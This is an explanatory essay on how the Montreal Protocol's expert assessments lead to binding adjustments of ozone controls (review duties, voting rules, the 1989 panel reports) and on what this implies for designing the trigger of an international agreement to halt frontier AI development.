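# Scientific assessments as triggers for treaty controls: the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC and a possible halt to frontier AI

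## What does it mean for a scientific assessment to trigger a treaty change?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its Parties (the states and regional organisations that the treaty binds) appoint expert panels to report on the ozone layer and on substitutes for these chemicals. At least every four years, the Parties must use such reports to reconsider the limits, which they may then tighten for all Parties without a new round of national approvals. The climate treaties also draw on a scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but its reports have less effect on what states must do. People who want an international limit on advanced artificial intelligence must likewise decide which experts would have to find what, and what the legal consequences would be.

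An assessment here is a report on the state of knowledge by a panel with a mandate from a treaty or an intergovernmental body. It is a trigger if what states are legally required to do, allowed to do or bound to accept depends on what the panel concludes. A report without this legal effect can still influence governments by alarming voters or embarrassing ministers. A treaty can also contain a trigger for years without it prompting anyone to act.

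### A framework convention and its protocol

States built the ozone regime in two steps. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, is a framework convention that sets up institutions and general duties but leaves numerical limits for later. The Montreal Protocol added those limits in September 1987. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* uses this pair as its example of a protocol based on a framework treaty, meaning a second agreement with specific obligations that carry out the general aims of the first.

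The first step towards ozone controls, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985; unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law), required little of governments. The Parties promised to cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against harm, but they did not cap any chemical. An annex lists substances that might affect the ozone layer, and it is broad enough to include carbon dioxide and water. One clause comes close to being a trigger. It requires the Parties to adopt measures to control activities within their jurisdiction "should it be found" that these damage, or are likely to damage, health or the environment by modifying the ozone layer. But the Convention doesn't make anyone responsible for that finding, set a threshold for it or attach a particular measure to it, so a government that preferred to wait could always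 reply that nobody had made such a finding yet.

The two steps are attractive because states can often agree that a problem deserves attention well before they agree on what to do about it. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, describes environmental treaty systems as designed for this situation, with obligations that often tighten as knowledge of the problem grows and ways of dealing with it emerge. A state must join the convention to join a protocol, but the two instruments stay legally distinct, and only the Parties to a protocol take decisions about it.

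### Why amendments are slow

Where a treaty requires ratification, a minister's signature does not bind the state. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains that signing expresses a willingness to continue the process. The state gives what the Council of Europe calls its "definitive consent" later, by ratifying the treaty. Ratification has no standard procedure. *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol* (Désert, 2008) notes that each country's constitution determines whether the legislature or the executive decides.

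The ozone treaties give an idea of how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The Vienna Convention needed only twenty ratifications, but it took three and a half years, from its adoption on 22 March 1985 to its entry into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). The Montreal Protocol was faster. It needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, and it took effect on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after negotiations ended. Britain deposited its ratification only sixteen days before that, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which reprints the text as signed.

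According to the United Nations, an amendment requires the same formalities as the original treaty. Under the general rules in the Centre for International Law's text of the Convention, a proposed amendment must circulate for six months before a meeting can adopt it. The Parties to the protocol first try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds vote. Each government must then decide whether to ratify it. Unless the protocol sets another figure, the amendment enters into force ninety days after two-thirds of the Parties have ratified it, and only among those that have. The others can stay under the old rules indefinitely. For a shared atmosphere, this uneven coverage may be a worse problem than the delay, since a state that has not ratified can keep producing what its neighbours have given up.

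The drafters of 1985 had a quicker procedure for less contentious matters. A new annex, which may deal only with scientific, technical and administrative subjects, takes effect after six months for every Party that has not objected in writing. In 1987 the negotiators went further for chemicals already on the Protocol's list and let the Parties adjust the limits for everyone by decision.

### What the 1987 Protocol controlled

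Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Halons are related compounds that contain bromine, and their main use was in fire extinguishers. Both are so stable near the ground that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine and bromine. Chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

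Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the process. A single chlorine atom may destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle. Bromine works in a similar way and does more damage per atom. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which raises the risk of skin cancer and harms crops and marine life.

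The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, as printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, covered five CFCs and three halons. It limited the weighted total for each group rather than the amount of each chemical. A Party multiplied its tonnage of each chemical by an "ozone depleting potential", a score for how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, then added up the results separately for CFCs and halons. Ten tonnes of CFC-11 (score 1.0) and ten of CFC-115 (score 0.6) counted as sixteen. A company could switch from one to the other as long as the national total stayed within the limit.

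The Protocol capped CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and at 50 per cent from July 1998. Halon consumption was only frozen at its 1986 level, beginning in 1992. Production limits followed the same steps but allowed an extra 10 or 15 per cent, chiefly to supply developing countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head could comply ten years late. The negotiators treated much of this as provisional. A note under the list of chemicals describes the scores as estimates that would need periodic revision. The last CFC cut would apply unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the Parties' total consumption, decided otherwise in the light of the expert assessments.

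### Four strengths of trigger

Suppose a treaty caps each of its thirty Parties' output of a harmful product at 100 units a year. Its expert panel then reports that the cap is too high, because harm sets in above 60. What happens next depends on the legal effect the treaty gives the report.

The weakest consequence is a review duty. The Parties must consider the report and reconsider the cap, but they need not change it. They can comply by debating the finding for an afternoon and keeping the cap at 100. If most of the Parties want 60, they must amend the treaty and wait for twenty ratifications before the new cap binds anyone, and ten states may still be producing 100 units years later. A review duty still has some force, because it puts the subject on the agenda at a fixed time and a government that wants to keep the current cap has to defend that position to the others, who have the report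 in front of them.

When an assessment is a legal precondition, it gives the Parties a power they would otherwise lack. The treaty now lets them lower the cap for all thirty by a two-thirds vote, without ratification, provided they act on the basis of an assessment. This condition also restrains the majority. If the panel had found 100 units harmless, twenty states that wanted a lower cap for some other reason, such as hurting a competitor's industry, would have had no grounds for using this procedure. That protection may persuade a state to accept the risk of losing a vote. But the cap stays at 100 if nobody calls for a vote or the vote falls short.

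Under a default rule, inaction has the opposite result. For example, the cap might drop to 60 six months after the report unless the Parties vote to stop it, so those who want to keep the old cap have to find the votes. The strength of the rule depends mostly on how many Parties it takes to block the change. If one Party's objection is enough, the rule is hardly stronger than a review duty, and if all thirty must object, it is close to automatic. The final CFC cut agreed in 1987 worked in a similar way, but a date triggered it rather than a finding, so the assessments mattered only if the Parties wanted to call the cut off.

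With an automatic rule, the Parties agree in advance how a scientific finding will change the controls. The treaty might set the cap at whatever safe level the panel gives in its latest report. If the panel reports 60, the cap becomes 60, and if it reports 45 four years later, the cap falls to 45 without a meeting of the Parties. Parties that dislike the result can amend the treaty or leave it. Political disputes still arise, first over the formula and later over who sits on the panel and how its report is worded, because the safe level stated in the report now has direct legal effect.

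Suppose that all thirty Parties attend and that it takes twenty votes either to lower the cap or to block a reduction. The four rules then give these caps:

| Trigger | Nobody proposes a vote | 15 want 60, 15 want 100 | 20 want 60 | 20 want 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review duty | 100 | 100 | 100 until an amendment is in force, then 60 for those that ratify | 100 |
| Legal precondition | 100 | 100 | 60 for all | 100 |
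| Default rule | 60 | 60 | 60 for all | 100 |
| Automatic rule | 60 | 60 | 60 for all | 60 for all |

If a meeting splits evenly, the old cap stays in place when the assessment is a legal precondition or has a weaker role, but the finding takes effect under a default rule or anything stronger. States that expect to disagree therefore have good reason to bargain harder over the move from a precondition to a default rule than over the other steps.

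An invented panel that answers with a number makes this look easier than it is. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on whether, how fast and at what cost industry can replace the controlled chemicals. According to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a UN Environment Programme guide for new delegates and panel members, TEAP does not evaluate policy issues or recommend policy, so the Parties must decide for themselves whether its findings mean that a cap is too high. A report of this kind is enough for a review duty or a legal precondition, but a default or automatic rule works only once the Parties have agreed which factual statement counts as the finding.

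### The idea of a halt protocol

A halt protocol for AI would be an agreement, negotiated in advance, to stop specified kinds of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) once certain conditions hold. The counterpart of the 100 units might be a cap on the computation that a developer may use to train a model. Several draft agreements propose such a cap.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap and asks when states should relax it, but the paper's comparison with the Vienna Convention is also relevant to how restrictions begin. In 1985 states were not certain enough to commit to specific measures, so they committed to research instead. Finke thinks AI negotiators cannot safely follow that order, because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear whereas AI development is fast and exponential. The paper therefore proposes imposing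 the restrictions from the first day and postponing only the conditions for lifting them. A halt protocol also settles the restrictions early, but they take effect only after a particular event, so its designers have to specify what the event is and who decides that it has occurred.

An advance agreement loses most of its value if it leaves the trigger open for governments to judge when the time comes. A treaty agreed only then could take effect too late. The Montreal Protocol entered into force fifteen months after it was signed, while Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. A government that stops its own developers while rivals carry on also loses the full benefit of their work and gains little safety, so each government needs to know that the others' duty begins on the same day as its own. A state that would refuse to halt today might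 still promise to halt if a specified condition were met, provided the condition is clear enough that the Parties do not spend the emergency arguing over whether it has been met.

A strong trigger may deter states from joining a treaty. Finke considers requiring a council of experts to approve any relaxation of limits, but expects states to resist this as a limit on their sovereignty. A state might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or the states together might be more or less cautious than the council. The objection looks even stronger against a council whose finding could shut down part of an industry than against one that only decides when it may restart.

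The question is which of the four strengths of trigger the ozone treaty actually has, and which would be workable for an AI halt. If the treaty only required governments to review the controls, training runs might continue while they deliberated. An automatic rule would avoid that, but the states with the largest AI industries might never sign it.

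## How does the Montreal Protocol turn an assessment into a binding control?

A report from one of the Montreal Protocol's panels has no legal force of its own. Before its findings can lead to a lower limit, a Party must propose one, the other Parties must receive the proposal six months before they meet, the meeting must adopt it, and the United Nations must notify every Party. Article 6 requires the Parties to review the controls regularly with the help of experts, and Article 2(9) lets them change the controls based on that review.

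### The duty to review

Article 6 requires the Parties to assess the Protocol's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information" (quoted from the Centre for International Law's consolidated text, which includes changes up to 2018). At least a year before each assessment, the Parties must convene panels of experts in these fields and decide their membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report.

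The Parties can review the controls more often than every four years. When they tightened the limits on CFCs and halons in London in June 1990, they also agreed to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). One review can therefore set the date of the next and the direction it should take.

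People usually call the panels' reports "the assessments", but under Article 6 the Parties assess the control measures, and the panels only "report their conclusions" to them beforehand. The Parties' 1989 instructions to the first panels, set out in the UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference for the panels*, likewise say that the experts were to report first and the Parties would then assess the controls at their own meeting. The power in Article 2(9) depends on "the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Read literally, the Parties meet that condition by carrying out their own review with the panels' reports in front of them. They do not need a panel to find that a limit is too high.

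### The panels and their instructions

In 1989 the First Meeting of the Parties endorsed four panels, on science, environmental effects, economics and technology. The science panel had to cover polar ozone, global trends and model predictions in chapters of 50 to 100 pages, with a ten-page summary for policymakers. The environmental panel looked at human health, plants, aquatic ecosystems, air quality and damage to materials. The economics panel had to compare the costs and benefits of different policies, including how finance and technology transfer would change the cost of giving up CFCs. The technology panel went through each use of the chemicals, from refrigerators and foams to solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers, and had instructions to "explore all options to phasing out the use of the controlled substances". The Protocol then required only a halving of CFC consumption and a freeze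 on halons, so the Parties were already asking about a stricter policy than they had agreed to.

All four expert reports were due in late August 1989, ten months before the Second Meeting of the Parties opened in London on 27 June 1990. An Integration Working Group, made up of the Parties' governments rather than experts, was then to merge the reports and use them to prepare recommendations on the controls. It had about two months, because the secretariat had to send out the consolidated report eight months before the meeting.

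The economic and technology panels merged in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The two subjects overlap, since a manufacturer's ability to replace a chemical depends partly on the cost of the replacement. Three panels remain: the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP), to which hundreds of scientists contribute, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, and TEAP. They write reports for the four-yearly reviews and carry out specific tasks that the Meeting of the Parties sets. In UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, for example, the Parties asked TEAP to review the alternatives to one family of chemicals in 2022 and every five years after that.

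According to UNEP's primer on TEAP, the panel should have about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from developing countries. Five technical options committees of about twenty members each do much of the detailed work, on foams, fire suppression, the pesticide methyl bromide, medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration. Only a Party can nominate someone to TEAP, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints members for renewable terms of up to four years. Each committee's co-chairs choose its other members in consultation with TEAP. Governments now have a more direct say in the selection than in 1989, when the panels' chairmen chose the experts.

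The Parties have much less control over what the experts write. Nobody who currently represents a Party may sit on TEAP or its committees. Members must follow conflict-of-interest rules and may not take instructions from a company or from the government that nominated them. Observers cannot attend the meetings, and only members and people designated by the panel or its committees receive drafts. Members agree their reports by consensus but must reflect minority views. TEAP forwards each committee's final report to the Parties with no changes except agreed corrections, though it may attach comments. A government that dislikes a finding can oppose the expert's reappointment or ask a different question next time, but it has no formal right to change the finding.

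### From reports to proposals

Parties normally propose changes to the treaty, and the panels do not draft them. Governments negotiate over the proposals in the Open-ended Working Group, which every Party may join. Under UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, which apply in nearly identical form to the Protocol, an open-ended group needs only a quarter of the Parties to be present and can decide by a simple majority. The yearly Meeting of the Parties cannot take a decision unless two-thirds of the Parties are present. The working group can also meet between these Meetings, and because its decisions bind nobody, delegations can use it to narrow the options before anyone has to commit.

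In 1990 the group met immediately before the London meeting. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates that the group and the meeting's officers had "hammered out" the agreement they were considering. It included faster cuts, controls on more chemicals and a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Several developing countries said that they could not meet the deadlines without more money and technology. The panels' findings had therefore become part of a bargain about who would pay before the parties made their decision.

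The Parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that is to adopt it. This gives governments time to consult their industries, but delegations may still amend the proposal, including its figures, during the meeting. The President can allow debate on an amendment circulated the same day. A government therefore knows in advance which limits are under discussion, but it may not know the exact figures it will vote on.

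### What an adjustment can do

Under Article 2(9), the Parties can change how much of a listed chemical states may produce or consume, and by when. They can also revise the scores that weight each chemical in a national total. At first these were only the ozone depleting potentials. In 2016 the Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of substitutes for the older chemicals. HFCs do little harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. The amendment's text, UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, also lets the Parties adjust global warming potentials, which compare the warming from a tonne of each chemical with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

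Once the Parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies them of it. The adjustment takes effect for all Parties six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date. Parties that voted against it cannot opt out. A state that cannot accept an adjustment can withdraw from the Protocol, but under the general rule in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), it may give notice only after four years as a Party, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Unless the state gave notice well before the vote, the new limit would normally bind it for some months before it could leave.

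The duty arises under international law, and governments still have to implement it at home. *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes two arrangements in US law. For the older chemicals, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update its schedules whenever the Parties adjust theirs. For HFCs, Congress wrote a schedule into a separate statute in 2020. If the Parties later sped up the international HFC schedule, the United States might need a new regulation or law to match it.

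The treaty's waiting periods limit how quickly an assessment can lead to a binding control. Suppose a Party submits a proposal on the day that a panel reports, and the secretariat circulates it at once. Six months must pass before the meeting, and usually six more between the depositary's notice and entry into force, so the new limit takes effect at least a year after the report unless the Parties shorten the second wait in their decision. Any Party can obtain an extraordinary meeting with the support of a third of the others, which would avoid waiting for the yearly meeting but would not shorten the six months' notice.

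In practice the last stage has taken longer than six months. The Parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The next set, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, took effect nearly ten months later, on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The six months start when the depositary sends its notice, not when the Parties vote, so any delay in sending the notice postpones the new limits.

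### The vote that Parties hold in reserve

The Parties must "make every effort" to adopt an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. The negotiators have changed the majority required for that vote.

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the Parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the Parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change that every other government supported. This was a reasonable safeguard for the states that would have to make most of the cuts, but it offered little to a country that used few CFCs and expected to use more. At the London meeting, Tolba counted a hundred UN members that had not yet joined the Protocol, and China and India attended only as non-Parties.

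The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption test with a double majority. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but it must also win a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other Parties voting. Abstentions do not count as votes. If 100 developing countries and 40 others vote, an adjustment needs at least 94 votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. Half of either group can therefore block a change, so 20 industrialised countries could defeat one that the other 120 Parties wanted. The new rule was not yet in force when the Parties adopted the London adjustments, so the 1987 rule still governed that decision.

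The Kigali Amendment added global warming potentials to the list in Article 2(9) and left the voting paragraph unchanged, so the existing voting rule covers both HFCs and global warming potentials. The companion decision, in which the Parties gave TEAP its programme of reviews, sets no special majority. An adjustment to the HFC schedule would follow the same steps as one to the CFC schedule.

As far as is known, the Parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never used the fallback vote. The texts of the adjustments do not confirm this. The London text, for instance, records only that the Meeting "decides". The possibility of a vote may still have an effect, because a delegation that blocks consensus alone knows that the others could outvote it and so has a reason to settle for a concession. That pressure disappears when half of either group shares the delegation's position,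 since the others could not then win the vote.

### Why new chemicals need an amendment

An adjustment can cut the limit on a listed chemical to zero, but it cannot add a chemical to the list. To add one, the Parties must follow the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, as Article 2(10) requires. They should also base this decision on the Article 6 assessments, but an amendment, unlike an adjustment, requires ratification.

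| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits, dates and scores for listed chemicals | Any part of the Protocol, including the list |
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds, with a majority in each group | Two-thirds |
| Ratification | Not needed | Needed from each Party |
| Entry into force | Six months after the depositary's notice, unless the decision sets another date | Ninety days after two-thirds of the Parties ratify, unless the amendment sets another condition |
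| Who must comply | All Parties | Parties that ratify |
| London, 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |

An amendment is formally easier to adopt than an adjustment, because it needs only a two-thirds vote and neither group of countries has a veto. The stricter voting rule for adjustments makes sense because a government that loses the vote cannot protect itself by declining to ratify, as it can with an amendment.

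The London meeting of June 1990 used both the adjustment and amendment procedures. The adjustments tightened the limits on the CFCs and halons already listed, while the Amendment added more chemicals and created the fund for developing countries. The Amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments. CRS reports that by 2022 every Party had ratified all four amendments that preceded the Kigali Amendment. Amendments can therefore reach the same coverage as adjustments, but how quickly they do so depends on when each government chooses to ratify.

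Negotiators can lower the number of ratifications an amendment needs, but this only brings it into force sooner. UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/1* confirms that the Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment through the Vienna Convention's procedure. However, they did not keep the Convention's usual two-thirds condition for entry into force. The HFC limits needed only twenty ratifications to begin on 1 January 2019, and the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the Amendment will begin in 2033 if at least seventy Parties have ratified it. By January 2022, more than five years after the Kigali meeting, 130 countries had joined the Amendment, and the United States was still considering it that March.

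An adjustment binds all Parties that have already accepted controls on the chemical concerned. A Party that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment, for example, has no HFC limits for an adjustment to tighten. Once it ratifies, the Parties can change its limits without seeking its legislature's approval again. A state that ratifies such an amendment therefore accepts both the current schedule and a procedure that may later make it stricter.

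The Parties have sometimes deliberately combined the two procedures. For three groups of chemicals that they brought under control in the early 1990s, they postponed setting the limits for developing countries. Article 5 of the Protocol required the Parties to decide the missing baselines, schedules and phase-out dates by 1 January 1996, through the adjustment procedure. Governments that ratified this text agreed to be bound by limits the Parties had not yet set.

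### Why the Parties remain free not to act

Under Article 2(9), the Parties "may decide whether" to make adjustments. They must hold the review, but they may leave every limit unchanged. The Protocol therefore combines the two weaker of the four strengths of trigger. Article 6 requires a review, and the assessment is a legal precondition for adjustments that bind all Parties without ratification. No finding changes a limit by default or by formula.

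The Parties have used this freedom. The consolidated text lists adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. None came between the 2007 and 2018 meetings, although a four-year cycle requires at least two reviews in that time. The Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, but they reviewed the existing schedules without adjusting them.

Even when the Parties agree that they must act, the science may not determine which limit they should set. At the London meeting, delegations generally accepted that recent data "left no doubt" about the danger to the ozone layer, but they disagreed about the deadline. Many developed countries wanted to end CFC use in 1997, while UNEP supported a phase-out by 2000 and preferably earlier. The meeting chose 2000. UNEP's record of the debate includes an observer group's estimate that Tolba's proposals would allow 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before production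 stopped, and the European Community's about 2 million.

The scores for individual chemicals are closer to a purely scientific question, but they too need a decision by the Parties. The Kigali Amendment lists many hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier group of substitutes, without a global warming potential. Under the treaty, that potential counts as zero until the Parties set a figure through the adjustment procedure, even if scientists have already published a reliable one.

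The 1996 deadline in Article 5 went further than the general rule because it required the Parties to reach a decision, not just carry out a review. But the treaty specified no consequence for missing the date and, as under the general rule, did not tie the content of the decision to any finding.

The legal precondition also restrains the majority less than it first appears to. The Parties carry out the assessment themselves and state in their own decision that the adjustment rests on it, and no outside body checks whether it does. A Party that thinks an adjustment has no basis in the evidence can start a dispute under the Vienna Convention, but unless both sides have accepted arbitration or the International Court of Justice, the case goes to a conciliation commission that can only make a recommendation. Opponents of a badly founded adjustment would have to rely mainly on persuading other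 delegations, and the panels' reports would be their best argument.

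## What did each round of assessment change?

The Parties have adjusted the Montreal Protocol's controls at seven meetings, from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018. The first six adjustments tightened the controls, mostly by bringing deadlines forward, and the last slightly relaxed one of them. To choose a deadline, the Parties wanted to know how much ozone an earlier date would save, so the panels needed a common measure for gases that differ widely in how long they last and how much damage they do.

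### How the panels compare schedules

A gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the total damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer before the gas is gone, compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Methyl chloroform, once a common industrial solvent, has three chlorine atoms per molecule, like CFC-11, and its molecules weigh almost the same. But most methyl chloroform breaks down in the lower atmosphere within a few years, while CFC-11 lasts about half a century, so far more of the CFC's chlorine reaches the ozone layer. The 1989 panels gave methyl chloroform an ODP of only 0.10 to 0.16. Even so, according to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on a meeting of governments in Nairobi, it was contributing about as much to ozone depletion at the time as CFC-11. Industry made a great deal of methyl chloroform, and much of the damage from CFC-11 was still to come.

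An ODP doesn't show when damage will happen, because it counts damage next year and next century alike. The size of the hole that opens over Antarctica each spring is also an unreliable guide to policy, because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's meteorological agency. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, which American government scientists blamed on an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). It covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, and one of the scientists estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

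To compare policies, the panels estimate how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine the stratosphere will hold in a given year. Since the 1990s they have expressed this as equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). In simplified form:

EESC(t) = Σ n f ρ(t − Γ) for the chlorine gases + α Σ n f ρ(t − Γ) for the bromine gases

For each gas, ρ is the concentration near the ground, and Γ is the time air takes to travel from there to the relevant part of the stratosphere, about three years for middle latitudes and five and a half for the poles. n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in each molecule, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released them by the time the air arrives. α is about 60 because a bromine atom destroys roughly sixty times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

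Suppose the air contains 220 parts per trillion of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms and a release fraction of 0.47. Its contribution is 220 × 3 × 0.47, or about 310 parts per trillion. Halon-1301, at 3.3 parts per trillion, has one bromine atom, a release fraction of 0.28 and a bromine weighting of 60, so it contributes 3.3 × 1 × 0.28 × 60, or about 55. The air contains almost seventy times as much CFC-11 as halon-1301, but the halon adds more than a sixth as much to the total. The panels add up the contributions of all the gases, project the total under each proposed schedule and find the year in which it returns to its level in 1980, before the large losses began. A stricter schedule brings that year forward or reduces the excess that builds up beforehand.

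### A worked example from 1989

In 1989 the panels still used a simpler measure than EESC, the total concentration of chlorine, which was then about 3 parts per billion. The Nairobi synthesis of their reports compared several options for 2050. It assumed that every country complied and that demand for goods and services using CFCs grew by 3 per cent a year. For the options that ended CFC use, it also assumed that HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes, would replace half of the CFCs.

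| Option | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) | Further ozone loss, tropics | Further ozone loss, high latitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1987 controls | about 8 | 1 to 4% | 4 to 12% |
| End CFCs, leave methyl chloroform uncontrolled | about 6 | 1 to 2.5% | 4 to 6% |
| End CFCs, freeze methyl chloroform | about 4.5 | little change | up to 4% |
| End CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | about 3.5 | little change | up to about 3% |

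Ending CFCs would remove about 2 parts per billion from the 2050 total. Controlling the two solvents as well would remove another 2.5. The 1987 treaty did not list either solvent, so the Parties could achieve less than half of this reduction by adjusting the existing limits. They needed an amendment for the rest.

None of these projections included the reactions on polar clouds that cause the Antarctic hole, so losses near the poles could have been worse than projected. But most of the models also left out the fact that carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction. In models that included this cooling, the projected high-latitude loss under the 1987 controls was lower, at between 3.5 and 7 per cent. The forecasts for chlorine were less uncertain than those for ozone, which helps explain why the panels used chlorine to compare policies. The synthesis was still inconsistent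 about chlorine, since another passage gives the 2050 level under the 1987 controls as about 9 parts per billion.

The synthesis also estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would add about five years to the time the atmosphere needed to fall below 2 parts per billion of chlorine, roughly the level at which the Antarctic hole had appeared. A year's emissions added more chlorine than natural processes could remove in several years. At the London meeting, many industrialised countries wanted to end CFC use in 1997 rather than 2000. If emissions had otherwise continued at the 1989 rate, the earlier date would have brought recovery forward by about fifteen years. The real difference was smaller because the proposals also cut CFC use before the final date, though CFCs already in refrigerators and foams would go on leaking after it. Tolba, the head of UNEP, had given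 a higher estimate in July, when he wrote in UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) that each year's delay would add "perhaps a decade".

### What the four panels reported

In 1987 governments acted on a theoretical prediction that continued growth in CFCs and halons would eventually thin the ozone layer. In 1989 the science panel reported that these chemicals had already thinned it. The evidence strongly indicated that chlorine and bromine from human sources were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Measurements from aircraft and ground stations showed the same chemistry in the Arctic, but not yet the same ozone losses. Over the northern middle latitudes, winter ozone had fallen by 3 to 5.5 per cent between 1969 and 1988, a drop that known natural processes could not explain.

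The panel also concluded that even if every country obeyed the treaty, atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century. The hole had appeared when chlorine was at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, so holding it at 3 would allow the hole to return every spring. To close the hole, governments would have to end emissions of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and choose their replacements carefully.

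The environmental panel could quantify only a few of the effects. It expected each 1 per cent loss of ozone to raise the incidence of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 per cent and of cataracts by 0.6 per cent, and to leave 100,000 more people blind worldwide in the long run. About half of the dozen plant species tested were sensitive to the extra ultraviolet light. Yields of some soybean varieties fell by up to a quarter under the radiation expected from a 25 per cent loss of ozone, a far greater loss than anyone projected outside the polar regions.

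The technology panel, with 110 experts from 22 countries, reviewed the uses of each chemical. It thought foam makers could end at least 95 per cent of their CFC use by 1995, and electronics firms and other solvent users could give up CFC-113 entirely by 2000. Car air conditioners would take longer, because vehicles already on the road would need CFCs well after that. Overall, the experts judged that by 2000 industry could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent, end the use of carbon tetrachloride except as a raw material, and cut methyl chloroform by at least 90 per cent. They could not agree on halons. Most favoured a phase-out by 2005, some expected a cut of at most 60 per cent within five years, and others thought any timetable premature until substitutes existed.

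The economics panel had 24 experts, far fewer than the technology panel. It called the benefits of protecting the ozone layer "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, but it did not value the benefits in money and said that global costs were hard to estimate. It concluded that industry could make the first half of the CFC cuts at little or no net cost, but that a complete phase-out in much less than ten years would be far more expensive because companies would have to scrap equipment early. It also concluded that the new substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, which mattered most to developing countries.

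### How governments merged the reports

Delegates from 29 Parties and 18 other countries met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September 1989 to combine the four reports. Robert Watson, the American co-chairman of the science panel, presented them with a synthesis that the panels' chairmen had already drafted. Experts and governments were less strictly separated than they later became. Victor Buxton of Canada, who chaired the meeting, was also a chairman of the technology panel whose findings it was considering.

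Some delegations objected that they had too little time to study the original reports, so they could not tell whether the synthesis represented them accurately. Others pointed out that few experts from developing countries had taken part, with only two on the economics panel. Several also rejected that panel's reasoning. They argued that companies would make the expensive substitutes only if governments banned or discouraged CFCs, so calling the switch affordable hid a cost that would fall hardest on countries that had not caused the problem.

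Buxton proposed, as a compromise, that the delegates treat their discussion as a "preliminary reading" and adopt the text ad referendum, which left governments free to revise it at later meetings. A small group under a Norwegian delegate redrafted the text. Governments could negotiate the wording, but any change had to come from the panels' reports. When some governments asked for a discussion of how CFCs warm the climate, the meeting allowed only an indirect reference and left the subject to the IPCC, which was then preparing its first report. The table of options came with a separate warning that it was not a direct summary of the panels' reports. The options were derived from the findings to help with policy choices.

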